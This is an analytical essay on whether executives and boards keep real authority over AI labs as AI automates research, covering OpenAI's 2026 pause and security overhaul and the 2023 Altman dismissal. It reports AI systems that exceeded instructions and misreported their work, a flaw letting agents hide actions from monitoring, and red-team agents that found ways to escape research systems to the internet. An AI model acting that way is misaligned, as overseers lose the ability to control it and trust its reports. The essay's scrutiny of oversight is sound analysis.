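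Outsiders have only partly confirmed that the changes work. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

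The right to stop also stayed mostly with the people who wanted to continue. OpenAI says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review its decisions about risk, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This gives people outside the research teams a formal role but does not show that either body has ever stopped something management wanted to do.

A more serious limitation is that OpenAI was responding to systems that disobeyed. A company has commercial and legal reasons to hold back a product that exceeds its instructions or misreports its work, because customers may leave and victims may sue. Testing an argument about systems that do what their users ask would require knowing whether OpenAI's leaders would hold back a model that every customer wanted and that passed every safety test if they disliked its effects on employment or politics. The events of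 2026 did not require them to make that choice.

### Who chooses the research

Pauses are rare, and leaders exercise much more of their authority by choosing what their staff work on. AI now does part of that work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude does this under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

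In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had a system able to carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

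These statements fit the critics' expectation that people will go on choosing goals after they hand over most of the work. They also show how quickly the handover can happen. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and Anthropic's figure is a step towards that. But leading a project differs from deciding what the company is for. To judge whether the supervisors have effective authority, one would also need to know how often they redirect Claude's projects and how much time they lose by doing so.

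For now, people often step in because they have to. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. An employer loses nothing when a supervisor rescues a failing task. Once the systems no longer need rescuing, every intervention will delay the work, and somebody will have to justify the delay.

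### A board that its staff overruled

OpenAI in November 2023 is a clear recent example of formal authority failing at an AI company, and the failure had little to do with what AI could do. A non-profit board controlled the company and had the right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November four of the six directors did so, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

Altman's dismissal took effect at once, and an interim chief executive took over. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis endangered. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter too. Late on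 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of those four directors left the board.

A law firm that later investigated for the new board concluded that the directors had acted within their powers. The case shows that a board can have an unquestioned right to decide but be unable to bear the consequences, and being able to bear them is one test of effective authority. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust in Altman, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the speed of its research, so the case is not an example of directors who tried to slow down AI and lost.

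OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman because the company could not run without its staff. Competition also contributed, since the employees could threaten to leave only because a rich company was ready to hire them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not form independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A board in charge of an automated laboratory could have dismissed Altman without fearing a letter from researchers threatening to quit. In that respect, automation could strengthen formal authority, as the critics expect.

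The present corporate cases are all weak tests of the 2025 argument, because companies still depend on their staff and the argument concerns institutions that no longer need people. The board was defeated because the company depended on its staff, so its defeat does not show that directors will be powerless in such institutions. During OpenAI's pauses in 2026, executives had employees who understood the systems well enough to investigate them and repair the safeguards, so the pauses do not show that executives without such employees could still stop.

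That may soon change. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. Its executives would still have the right to order a pause, but they would depend on AI systems to tell them when to pause and when it was safe to resume.
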